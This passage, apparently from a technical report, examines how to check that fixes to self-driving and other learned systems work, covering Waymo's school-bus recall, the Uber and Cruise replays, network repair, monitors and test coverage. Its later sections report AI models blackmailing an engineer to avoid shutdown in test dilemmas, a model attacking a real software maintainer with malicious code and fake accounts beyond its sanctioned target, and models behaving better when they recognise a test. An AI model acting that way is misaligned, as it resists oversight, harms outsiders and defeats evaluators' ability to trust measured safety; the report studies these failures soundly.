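| PlanTF | Adapters with projection | 32 | 9 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Full retraining | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Adapters | 48 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Adapters with replay | 48 | 1 | 2 |
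| Diffusion Planner | Adapters with projection | 48 | 1 | 3 |

The worst result came from one of the smallest edits. Diffusion Planner's adapters made up 0.61 per cent of its parameters, yet after training them alone, it failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it used to pass. The share of a network that a maker changes therefore indicates very little about how much the driving changed. The order of the updates also mattered. When the same planner learned the groups in reverse, the adapters avoided most of that damage, and its average driving score ended at 0.776, compared with 0.318 in the original order and 0.823 before any update.

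Li and colleagues also ran a test that takes less compute, comparing the path each planner proposed with the path recorded in the log. PlanTF's final version beat the original on this test in 6 of 12 runs, but it scored worse than the original in all 12 when it drove in the simulator.

These updates trained the planners seven times on whole groups of mostly ordinary scenarios, and the test covered only 56 scenarios. A single careful fix after an incident should do less damage. But none of the methods in the table measurably improved on the original planner's driving, which counts against the assumption that more training data can only help.

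### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with the August 2025 regression, when new predictions caused an older feature for staying out of buses' way to activate at the wrong time. A car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the new software was in wide use by mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded while the stop arm was still out. Waymo detected this through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known event of its kind. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after an incident in Georgia. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there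 had probably been other incidents.

On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix, a change outside the normal release schedule. It reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The diagnosis was better than most because Waymo could identify which release started the problem, which feature misfired and why. On 2 December its Safety Board decided on a recall, and on 10 December the company filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the remedy.

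By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had been complaining for weeks. In a 24 November email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) wrote on NHTSA's behalf that the district had documented 19 illegal passes and wanted the cars off the road while pupils were being picked up and dropped off. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that five more incidents occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo, which believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, declined to suspend service. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the district's count at 20 for the school year by early January.

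The November incidents are not conclusive by themselves. Cars received the hotfix over 12 days, so a car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have had the old software. There is no such doubt about the events in January.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent Waymo's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped, four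 of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt.

The hotfix may have worked as intended that morning. It made the car prioritise staying stopped only for buses with active signals, and the human agent had just told the car that the signals were not active. The fix changed only how the car made decisions, but the error came from the agent, who supplied a fact those decisions relied on. When the NTSB published its account on 3 March, it had not determined a probable cause and was also investigating a similar incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

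In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency will look for the causes of the incidents since the fix, which make up most of those it has identified. A fix that reduced the rate of incidents could still be followed by most of them, because the fault was widely deployed for only about two months before the fix and the period since has been much longer. For example, if there were ten incidents a month for two months and then three a month for nine, most would come after a fix that cut the rate by 70 per cent. The website Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but citations are an incomplete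 count of incidents, since the first known event did not lead to one.

Before release, Waymo could have looked for the original regression by running the old and new software on every recorded encounter with a stopped school bus and listing the cases in which the old version waited and the new one moved off. Engineers testing only whether the new predictions were more accurate could easily have missed the regression, because the predictions may well have been better on average.

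### Training the new version to agree with the old

The simplest way to confine retraining is to penalise the new version during training for departing from the old one. Yan and colleagues made the penalty six times as heavy on examples that the old network had classified correctly, so that the new network would keep its successes without copying its mistakes. When they retrained a network of the same design, the penalty cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent of the test images and raised the error rate only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Averaging the answers of 16 networks cut flips to 1.70 per cent, but they considered this too computationally demanding for large-scale use. In the test with new categories, the best method that Ricci and colleagues tried cut negative flips from 6.14 to 3.49 per cent and also lowered the error rate.

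A maker should probably use a method such as replay whenever it retrains a component. But the benefit is an average over a test set and isn't guaranteed in any particular scene. Replay almost eliminated losses for Diffusion Planner, but PlanTF still failed 9 of the 32 scenarios it used to pass.

### Repairing a network with a proof

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that does come with a guarantee. The engineer lists some inputs, sets a constraint on the output for each, such as "brake by at least 0.7", and picks one layer of the network to edit. The algorithm then uses two copies of the network. The first stays unchanged and determines which units are switched on for each input. The second uses that pattern to compute the output, and only its weights change.

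This separation removes the nonlinearity that made side effects hard to calculate. With the pattern of active units fixed, the output depends linearly on the edited layer's weights, much as it did in the two-weight example. Finding a smallest edit that meets all the constraints becomes a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely. The solver either returns an edit or shows that no edit to that layer can meet them all.

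The method can also cover a region containing infinitely many inputs, provided the region is a polytope (a shape with flat sides) and the network is built from linear pieces. For example, the line from a daylight photograph of a cone to a darkened copy contains every level of darkness in between. The network divides this line into segments, and its output changes linearly along each one. If the output is at least 0.7 at both ends of a segment, it is at least 0.7 everywhere between them. The algorithm therefore needs to repair only the ends of the segments, or the corners of the pieces if the region has more dimensions, to guarantee the behaviour at every level of darkness.

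The guarantee is much stronger than a replay's because it includes inputs that nobody has tested, but it applies only within the region. The edited weights also process every other scene, so the engineer still has to measure how the repair affects results on ordinary test data. The region also has to have few corners. A line segment has only two, but a box that lets each of 100 pixels vary independently has 2^100, which is more than 10^30. And nobody knows how to describe all the images of a school bus with its stop arm out, from any angle and in any weather, as a flat-sided region of pixel values.

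A guarantee can also cover the rest of the network's behaviour. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds a patch designed to act on the linear piece around the faulty input and to have little or no effect elsewhere. This method limited side effects better than earlier ones across a set of benchmarks. However, linear pieces can be tiny, so a photograph of the same cone taken a moment later may fall into a different piece, where the fault remains. The repair that is safest under the third premise is therefore weak under the second, removal. A maker that broadens the patch to cover more dusk scenes increases the risk of harm elsewhere.

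### Rechecking only what the change could affect

A maker that has proved certain properties of the old version can sometimes show that they still hold without proving them all again. In the two-weight example, suppose the maker had proved that braking never exceeds 0.8 when the first input is between 0 and 1 and the second is between −1 and 0. The original fix, (0.4, 0.2), can raise the output in that range by at most 0.4. If the old maximum was 0.3, the new one is at most 0.7, so the property still holds. If the old maximum was 0.5, the bound becomes 0.9, and the maker has to check the property again. It may still hold, because the old maximum and the largest increase may occur at different inputs.

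For a system made of several programs, the corresponding approach is to write down what each program may assume about the others and what it must guarantee. If the changed program still meets its guarantees, proofs about the other programs still hold. In the school-bus regression, the feature that kept cars from blocking buses relied on predictions about the bus, and it worked only if those predictions did not make a stopped, loading bus look like one that was waiting to get past. If Waymo had written this condition down as a requirement on the prediction software, the August release could have failed a check before it reached the road. No public evidence shows whether Waymo had done so, and such requirements are easy to overlook before an incident makes them obvious.

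The FDA asks device makers for a change impact analysis even after small changes, followed by tests of "unchanged but vulnerable portions of the system". Part of this work can be automated. Su and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to read a code change and propose situations that the change might disturb. The tool also looks up why developers last edited the same lines. In the scrollbar case, developers had earlier altered the lines for the search box, which is a good reason to test searching. The tool then runs the old and new versions side by side and compares the screens. It found 26 previously unknown bugs in four programs, although developers judged two of them to be intended behaviour. On average, checking a change cost $5.99 and took about 55 minutes.

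This works because a hand-written program has a history and a structure that people can follow. When a maker retrains a whole network, every weight may change, so there is no unchanged part to exclude and every property has to be treated as affected. Rechecking only some properties is then risky unless the maker can bound how far the output has moved, as in the two-weight example. In either case, the check covers only the properties that somebody thought to state.

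### A monitor that overrides the learned part

The remaining approach is to enforce the most important property outside the learned component. A separate, simple program checks the component's commands and replaces any that would break a fixed rule. If this monitor is correct, has a safe action available and acts early enough, the rule holds whatever the learned component does, even after retraining. This is the only method here that protects against future changes. The radiation-detecting circuit that AECL announced for the Therac-25 in 1987 served the same purpose in hardware.

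Safety then depends on the three conditions. For example, a monitor might have to stop a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) before it hits something. If the monitor takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the car travels 10 metres before braking and about 33 while braking, so the monitor must step in at least 43 metres away. On a wet road that halves the braking, that distance rises to about 77 metres. A monitor designed for dry roads could follow its rule correctly there, and the car would still hit the obstacle because braking began too late.

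Current driving systems use checks of this kind. *DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner whose network proposes many paths at once. A selector rejects any path that the car could not physically follow or that would cause a collision. In the production version, a rule-based planner takes over if no path survives. The version demonstrated on a real vehicle lacked this fallback, so the demonstration does not show how well the handover works.

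Adding a layer after a learned planner guarantees little unless someone has proved what the layer enforces. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a layer that refines a planner's output on 220 simulated routes. Collisions fell from 117 to 97, which is an improvement but not a guarantee of safety. The rate per kilometre fell by a larger proportion, from 8.19 to 5.62, because the cars also travelled further. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing the part of the layer that rewards progress cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the car completed 15 routes instead of 22. Makers of monitors face the same trade-off between caution and progress, and a car that stops too readily can also cause harm by blocking an ambulance or being hit from behind.

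The monitor also needs information from a source other than the component it is checking. If it gets its list of obstacles from the perception software that missed the cones, it will approve the path into the closed lane. For school buses, a suitable rule might be to stay stopped while a stop arm is out, and to detect the arm separately from any prediction of what the bus will do. That would probably have prevented the failures of autumn 2025. On 12 January, the car's software could not identify with confidence what it had detected, and the human agent it queried gave the wrong answer. A monitor that overruled the agent might have kept the car in place, but it would also have left cars stranded whenever their software misidentified a parked bus as one that was loading.

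## Replaying the incident in simulation

A fix can leave the rest of the system unaffected and still fail to prevent a repeat of the incident that prompted it. Developers usually check whether the fix works by replaying the incident in simulation.

Engineers start with the car's logs, which hold the sensor data, the objects the software detected, the paths it planned and the commands it gave. They add the map, the weather and any outside evidence, such as a bystander's video, and rebuild the scene. They should first run the software the car had at the time. If the simulated car doesn't crash, the reconstruction is missing something that mattered. If it crashes as the real car did, they swap in the new software, change nothing else and run the scene again.

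Then they compare the two runs. Besides whether the car hit anything, they need to compare when each version detected the hazard, how it classified it, and when it started to brake. A car that stops because its software mistook a pedestrian for a parked van has passed by luck, and might not stop for the next pedestrian.

### Where a recording stops being valid

The simplest method, log replay, runs the new software on the recorded sensor data to see what it would do. The data are real, including the glare and the noise, so log replay is a very good test of perception. But the recording shows the road only from the path the car took under the old software.

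Log replay is a good test of the new software's first decision but a bad test of later ones, because the recorded images don't change in response to what the software does. Suppose the old version never braked, and the new one starts braking four seconds before the recorded impact, slowing the car by 3 metres per second every second. The car should be 1.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second, 6 metres after two and 13.5 metres after three. But the images still show the pedestrian getting closer at full speed, as if the brakes had failed. The new software may then brake harder or swerve in response to a situation that could not have occurred.

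Replaying an incident with an insulin pump has the same problem. If the new software gives a smaller dose at two o'clock, the glucose readings recorded at three are no longer the ones the patient would have had.

A closed-loop simulation works out the consequences of each action by moving the car as the new software commands, generating the sensor data for the new position and letting other road users react. Each of these steps adds an assumption. For example, another car may have been following 20 metres behind at the same speed, in which case the simulated result is only as reliable as the model of that car's driver. If the engineers leave the following car on its recorded path, it runs into the braking car after about 3.7 seconds, which is probably a false alarm, because most drivers would have braked. If they give it a driver who always reacts at once, it never hits anything, and the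 simulation overstates how safe the new software is.

Some closed-loop simulators skip the sensors and give the planning software a ready-made list of objects. That saves a lot of computing, but it assumes that perception works, so it can't test a fix to perception.

The choice of method can reverse a result, as it did in some runs when Li and colleagues tested their retrained PlanTF planner with both methods.

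### What Uber claimed about the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking down.

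Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and to brake in an emergency without the delay. It then replayed the crash in simulation with a September 2018 version of the software. Uber told the NTSB that this version would have correctly classified the woman at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and prevented the crash.

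The last step is easy to believe. At 44 mph the car covers about 79 metres in 4 seconds. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, less than half of what even the old software allowed, would stop it in about 65 metres. The claim therefore depends on whether the new software would have recognised her at 88 metres, and hardly at all on how well Uber simulated the brakes.

Log replay is the right way to test that, but the NTSB's two reports describe Uber's run differently. The automation report says Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, while the final report says it simulated the circumstances, including the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. If Uber gave the software her positions directly, the run was a much weaker test of perception. The September version also contained other changes, so the result does not show which change mattered.

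Uber resumed road testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each vehicle. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the braking delay. That was reassuring for slow driving, but the Tempe road had a 45 mph limit, and false alarms are more dangerous at that speed. The NTSB accepted that some of the changes could have altered the outcome in Tempe, but still recommended that Uber finish building its safety management system. Uber's agreement in December 2020 to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, is not evidence for or against the fix.

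### What Cruise claimed in its recall filings

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, made the same kind of claim about three incidents. A replay could support some of these claims much better than others.

On 23 March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The bus's rear section had hidden its front section, and the software predicted that both would keep moving although the bus was slowing down. Cruise updated all its cars two days later. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the issue "would not recur" but does not describe the test. Log replay would be fairly reliable here, because a bus driver who is slowing down seldom reacts to the car behind. But until 29 March, four days after the update, Cruise was still investigating the conditions in which the fault could arise, so it released the fix before it had finished working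 out what the fix had to cover.

A crash on 3 June 2022 is much harder to replay. A Cruise car was turning left when its software predicted that an oncoming car, doing about 40 mph in a right-turn lane, would turn into its path. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. The other car then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit it. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software released in July "would have selected a different path that averted the collision". But the other driver changed course after the Cruise car braked, perhaps in response, and might have acted differently if the Cruise car had taken another path. Supporting the claim therefore requires a model of how that driver would have reacted, and Cruise did not describe one.

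Cruise had suspended such left turns after the crash, then gradually reintroduced them with the new software. In December 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into hard braking by Cruise's cars. The inquiry led to another recall, which Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes. The July update may well have handled the June crash correctly, but replaying that crash could not have shown how often the cars braked hard elsewhere.

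The third claim was the narrowest. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The software mistook this for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her forward. Cruise wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that with the update the car "would have remained stationary". It did not claim that the car would have avoided hitting her. Besides replaying the event, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and simulating comparable circumstances to find out when the fault could recur.

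Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023 and put the update into its supervised test cars. In December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding it. Cruise therefore never tested the update in driverless cars on public roads.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

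If the new software crashes in a faithful reconstruction of the incident, the fix has failed, and good results in other tests can't show that it would have prevented the incident. A pass is evidence that the fix would have prevented this incident, but it is evidence of very little else.

A fix that covers only the reported case passes the replay as easily as one that removes the cause, so an engineer who thought the two equally likely before the replay should still think so afterwards. Telling them apart requires a test on which they would give different results. Driving on public roads eventually provides such tests. For example, Waymo's cars entered new road closures in November 2026, after its June remedy.

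Engineers can get some of that evidence earlier by varying the incident. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) hit a pedestrian on a straight road on a clear night. Its headlights reached 60 metres, and she stepped out 4 seconds before the car would have reached her. The maker has changed the software so that the car starts braking half a second after she is both in the road and in view, and slows by 6 metres per second every second.

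At speed *v*, the car needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres to stop. The distance available is the smallest of three: the sensors' range, the line of sight along the road, and *v* times the number of seconds between the pedestrian stepping out and the car reaching her. The table gives the distance left over, in metres, when fog cuts the sensors' range to 40 metres, when a bend hides her until the car is 35 metres away, and when she steps out only 2 seconds before the car reaches her.

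| Speed | As in the incident | Fog | Bend | Steps out late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 27 | 27 | 22 | 7 |
| 15 m/s | 34 | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| 20 m/s | 17 | −3 | −8 | −3 |

In the replay itself, shown in the middle cell of the first column of results, the car stops with 34 metres to spare. It also passes all five variants that change only one condition. The three failures occur only when the car is going faster and something else has also changed, so an engineer who varied one condition at a time would have missed all three.

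A fix can fail somewhere in the grid and still be useful. In fog, a car travelling at 20 metres per second still hits the pedestrian, but braking slows it to about 6 metres per second before impact. Replaying the original incident could not have revealed this failure, which the maker might address by improving the software or limiting the car's speed in fog.

The grid supports a claim about a small family of events, which is much more than the replay alone supports. It still provides no evidence about variations its designer left out, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair. With five values for each of ten conditions, a full grid would have nearly ten million cells, so the maker has to choose which ones to run.

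### How to judge the simulator

Running the old software in the simulation is a useful way to check the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is good, the old software should make the same errors at the same moments as it did on the road. In the Tempe crash, according to the NTSB's timeline, the software classified the woman as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact, an unknown object at 5.2 seconds, a vehicle again at 4.2 and a bicycle at 2.6. A simulation that reproduced this sequence would deserve much more trust than one that only ended in a collision. The NTSB does not mention such a run in its accounts of Uber's simulation.

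Engineers can also drive the real car on a test track, simulate the same runs and measure the difference. How much this error matters depends on the margin. If simulated stopping distances are wrong by up to 5 metres, the result with the 34-metre margin in the table still holds, but the results in three of the twelve cells could be wrong. An error measured on a dry track at 15 metres per second is also weak evidence of the error on a wet road at 20.

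Rendered sensor data need a separate check, because a neural network may respond to details in a rendered image that no person would notice. Engineers can render a scene they have also filmed and see whether the network detects the same objects in both.

An incident can sometimes be recreated physically instead of in a simulator. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the Tempe crash on a closed track with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model and year, with its factory emergency braking switched on, either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber had disabled that braking system during its tests because of possible radar interference, but left it on after the crash. The track test was good independent evidence for this part of Uber's remedy, although it did not test Uber's own software.

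Under official guidance, the maker has to show that a simulation is credible for a particular use. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) covers a simulation's capabilities, its accuracy against real data, the soundness of its code and data, the competence of the people using it, and its fitness for the specific system and operating domain. The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational modelling for medical devices ties the amount of evidence to the risk, so a simulation needs more validation if the decision relies heavily on it and if a wrong decision could do serious harm. By that standard, a company needs only modest evidence that a replay is credible if it uses the replay to choose between two designs, but a great deal if it offers the replay as the main reason to put driverless cars back on the road.

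### Why a test that shaped the fix cannot measure it

Even a perfect simulator gives misleading results if the engineers developed the fix using the same replay. They usually adjust the software until the replay passes, so it is bound to pass eventually.

Suppose developers try 20 independent edits, none of which addresses the real fault, but each of which has a 10 per cent chance of passing the replay by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If they release an edit that passed, it still has only a 10 per cent chance of passing a comparable test they haven't used.

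The remedy is to set some tests aside before work on the fix begins and run them only at the end. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* applies this approach to AI agents. It recommends generating training data for the kinds of situation in which a system did badly, then checking the fix on randomised scenarios of those kinds that were not in the training data. If the engineers adjust the fix again after seeing the results, those tests are no longer held out and they need new ones.

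It is harder to decide how different the held-out tests should be. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from the AI company Anthropic. Its language models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious fix was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train a model on responses in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave.

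On three tests of this kind, the first attempt at a fix reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of bad behaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on better responses, which also gave ethical reasons, reduced it to about 3 per cent, and training on a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation.

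In another set of training examples, which looked much less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these examples improved the model's test scores as much as about 85 million tokens of imitation test cases had, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. The researchers could not have told from the test scores alone which training had worked more generally.

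Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can be worse than useless, because it hides a problem the test would otherwise have detected. They consider it sensible, though, for narrow faults, such as one specific trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Likewise, training a driving system on articulated buses is reasonable if its fault really is confined to them, but the maker has to establish that with evidence other than the test it trained on.

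### When the system can recognise the test

Another difficulty is that language models can sometimes tell that a scenario is artificial and behave differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it replayed one of its own incidents.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

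*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replay. On long tasks, a model's earlier work is condensed into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack and let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced realistic responses to the model's commands, so the test was closed-loop.

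Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated, so the researchers tested whether it had simply been mistaken. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed, even though it now usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A fix that only gave the model better information about its targets would probably not have been enough to stop the attacks.

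The researchers also ran the replay on other models, and five of them frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, and the researchers had no attacking runs from it to analyse. But it also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and models that noticed this generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training.

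Better test recognition could by itself greatly reduce the measured attack rate. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test and attacks half the time when it doesn't. An old version that recognises 10 per cent of tests would attack in 45 per cent of test runs, and a new version that recognises 90 per cent would attack in 5 per cent. Both versions would still attack half the time in real situations that they took to be real.

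Researchers can limit the comparison to runs in which neither version mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed such high awareness of the simulation that Järviniemi and colleagues left its results out of this replay. Newer models also do not always look safer in simulations. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used a different set of scenarios and found that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

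Järviniemi and colleagues advise against also discounting the failures, even if the model knew it was in a simulation and its attacks harmed nobody. In July, Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real people.

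## Coverage arguments: from tested situations to untested ones

No matter how many variations of an incident engineers simulate, the system will later encounter situations they didn't test. To claim that the system will handle those too, its maker needs a coverage argument with three parts: a defined set of situations, a measure of how much of that set the tests covered, and a reason to think the system will behave similarly in the untested situations.

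A coverage argument depends mostly on the reason for expecting untested situations to turn out like the tested ones. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second detects a wall and stops short of it. At a lower speed the car needs less room to stop, so if it detects the wall at the same distance it will stop then too, and a single test covers every lower speed. But if a neural network recognises cones at noon and under street lights at midnight, no law of physics implies that it will recognise them at dusk, and another thousand tests at noon would not show that it will.

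In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, imagines a learned component trained on data from dry roads and wet roads. A road that is still damp after rain is somewhere between the two, and the component may arbitrarily treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) defines a coverage argument as the claim that safety-relevant situations are very likely to be either known already or so similar to known ones that the right answer follows automatically. For example, a photograph of a cone shifted slightly to the left still shows a cone. Engineers can use such similarity to generate new tests with little effort, but it does not guarantee that the network will also give the right answer.

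### Coverage of code

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have run. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires its strictest form of coverage, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

A car might be programmed to brake if an object is in its path and is either within 40 metres or moving towards the car. One test in which all three conditions are true runs every line of the code, including the braking command. A second test in which all three are false produces the decision not to brake. Yet both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", or had left out the condition about movement.

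MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here, out of eight possible combinations.

| Test | In path | Within 40 m | Moving towards car | Should brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the object is in the path, tests 1 and 3 only in its distance, and tests 3 and 4 only in its movement. Test 1 exposes the mistyped "and", and test 4 exposes the forgotten condition. But all four would pass even though 40 metres may be too short on a wet road. The rule has no condition for wet roads, and coverage of the existing code cannot reveal that one is missing.

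Generalising from tests is fairly reasonable for hand-written software, because two inputs that satisfy the same conditions follow the same path through the program, which usually treats them alike. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and it runs much the same lines for every image. One photograph of an empty road can therefore achieve full code coverage of a network that has never been shown a cone. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure.

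### Coverage of neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A full test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks, so neuron coverage at least distinguishes between cases where code coverage would be complete.

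It is much less clear that covering more neurons finds more faults. In a network of 100 neurons, two tests that each activate a different half achieve full coverage, but they try only two of the 2^100 possible combinations of neurons being on or off. The network can also give different answers for two images that activate the same neurons to different degrees. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews finer measures, including a version of MC/DC for neural networks.

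The experiments are mostly discouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of sets of test images with the number of faults they revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the result stated in its title. According to *D-Score* (2023), earlier evaluations had even linked higher neuron coverage to fewer detected defects and less natural test images. One likely explanation is that a program can activate rarely used neurons by distorting an image until it no longer resembles anything a car would encounter.

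Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed an earlier result that searching for failures by raising coverage works less well than gradient-based search, which alters an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. They also found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects the coverage-driven search had uncovered. A maker that retrains on one family of failures should therefore not assume that it has fixed another.

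### Combinations of conditions

Engineers can instead measure how much of the outside world the tests cover. They list the conditions that might matter, such as light, weather, road type and traffic, and choose a few values for each. Ten conditions with four values each give 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per simulation, one computer would take about two years to run them all.

All-pairs testing needs far fewer tests, because it requires only that every pair of values from two different conditions occur together in some test. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations in total. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of conditions. At least 16 tests are therefore necessary to cover the 16 combinations of any one pair, and a well-chosen set of 28 is enough to cover all 720.

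Generalising from these 28 tests assumes that no failure depends on more than two conditions. Each failure in the earlier braking example needed a higher speed and one other change, so all-pairs testing with suitable values would have found them. But ten conditions have 120 × 64 = 7,680 combinations of three values, and 28 tests can include at most 3,360 of them, or 44 per cent. If the car fails only when dusk, merging traffic and widely spaced cones coincide, the tests will more likely than not miss that failure.

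All these counts also depend on which conditions are listed. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose makers list "doors" but not what the doors are made of, although some sensors cannot detect translucent ones. Adding detail quickly increases the number of combinations. Splitting every value in two would raise the million above to more than a billion.

Some differences are hard to put on such a list. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, but at the fixed sign the car should go once the way is clear, while at the road worker's sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

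### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but mistakes a cone for something else. The standard divides situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous for the system. The table uses cones as an example.

| | Known | Unknown |
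|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Cones at dusk, after the incident | Cones at dusk, before the incident |
| Not hazardous | Cones at noon, tested | Cones in snow, untested but handled correctly |

Developers have to make both hazardous groups acceptably small. An incident moves a situation from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous, and a successful fix then moves it to known and not hazardous. How many similar situations move with it depends on the diagnosis. If the fix covers only one arrangement of cones at dusk, the other arrangements stay in the groups they were in.

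A software change can also move situations the other way, from known and not hazardous to unknown and hazardous, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with stopped school buses. A list of situations known to be safe is therefore valid only for the version the maker tested.

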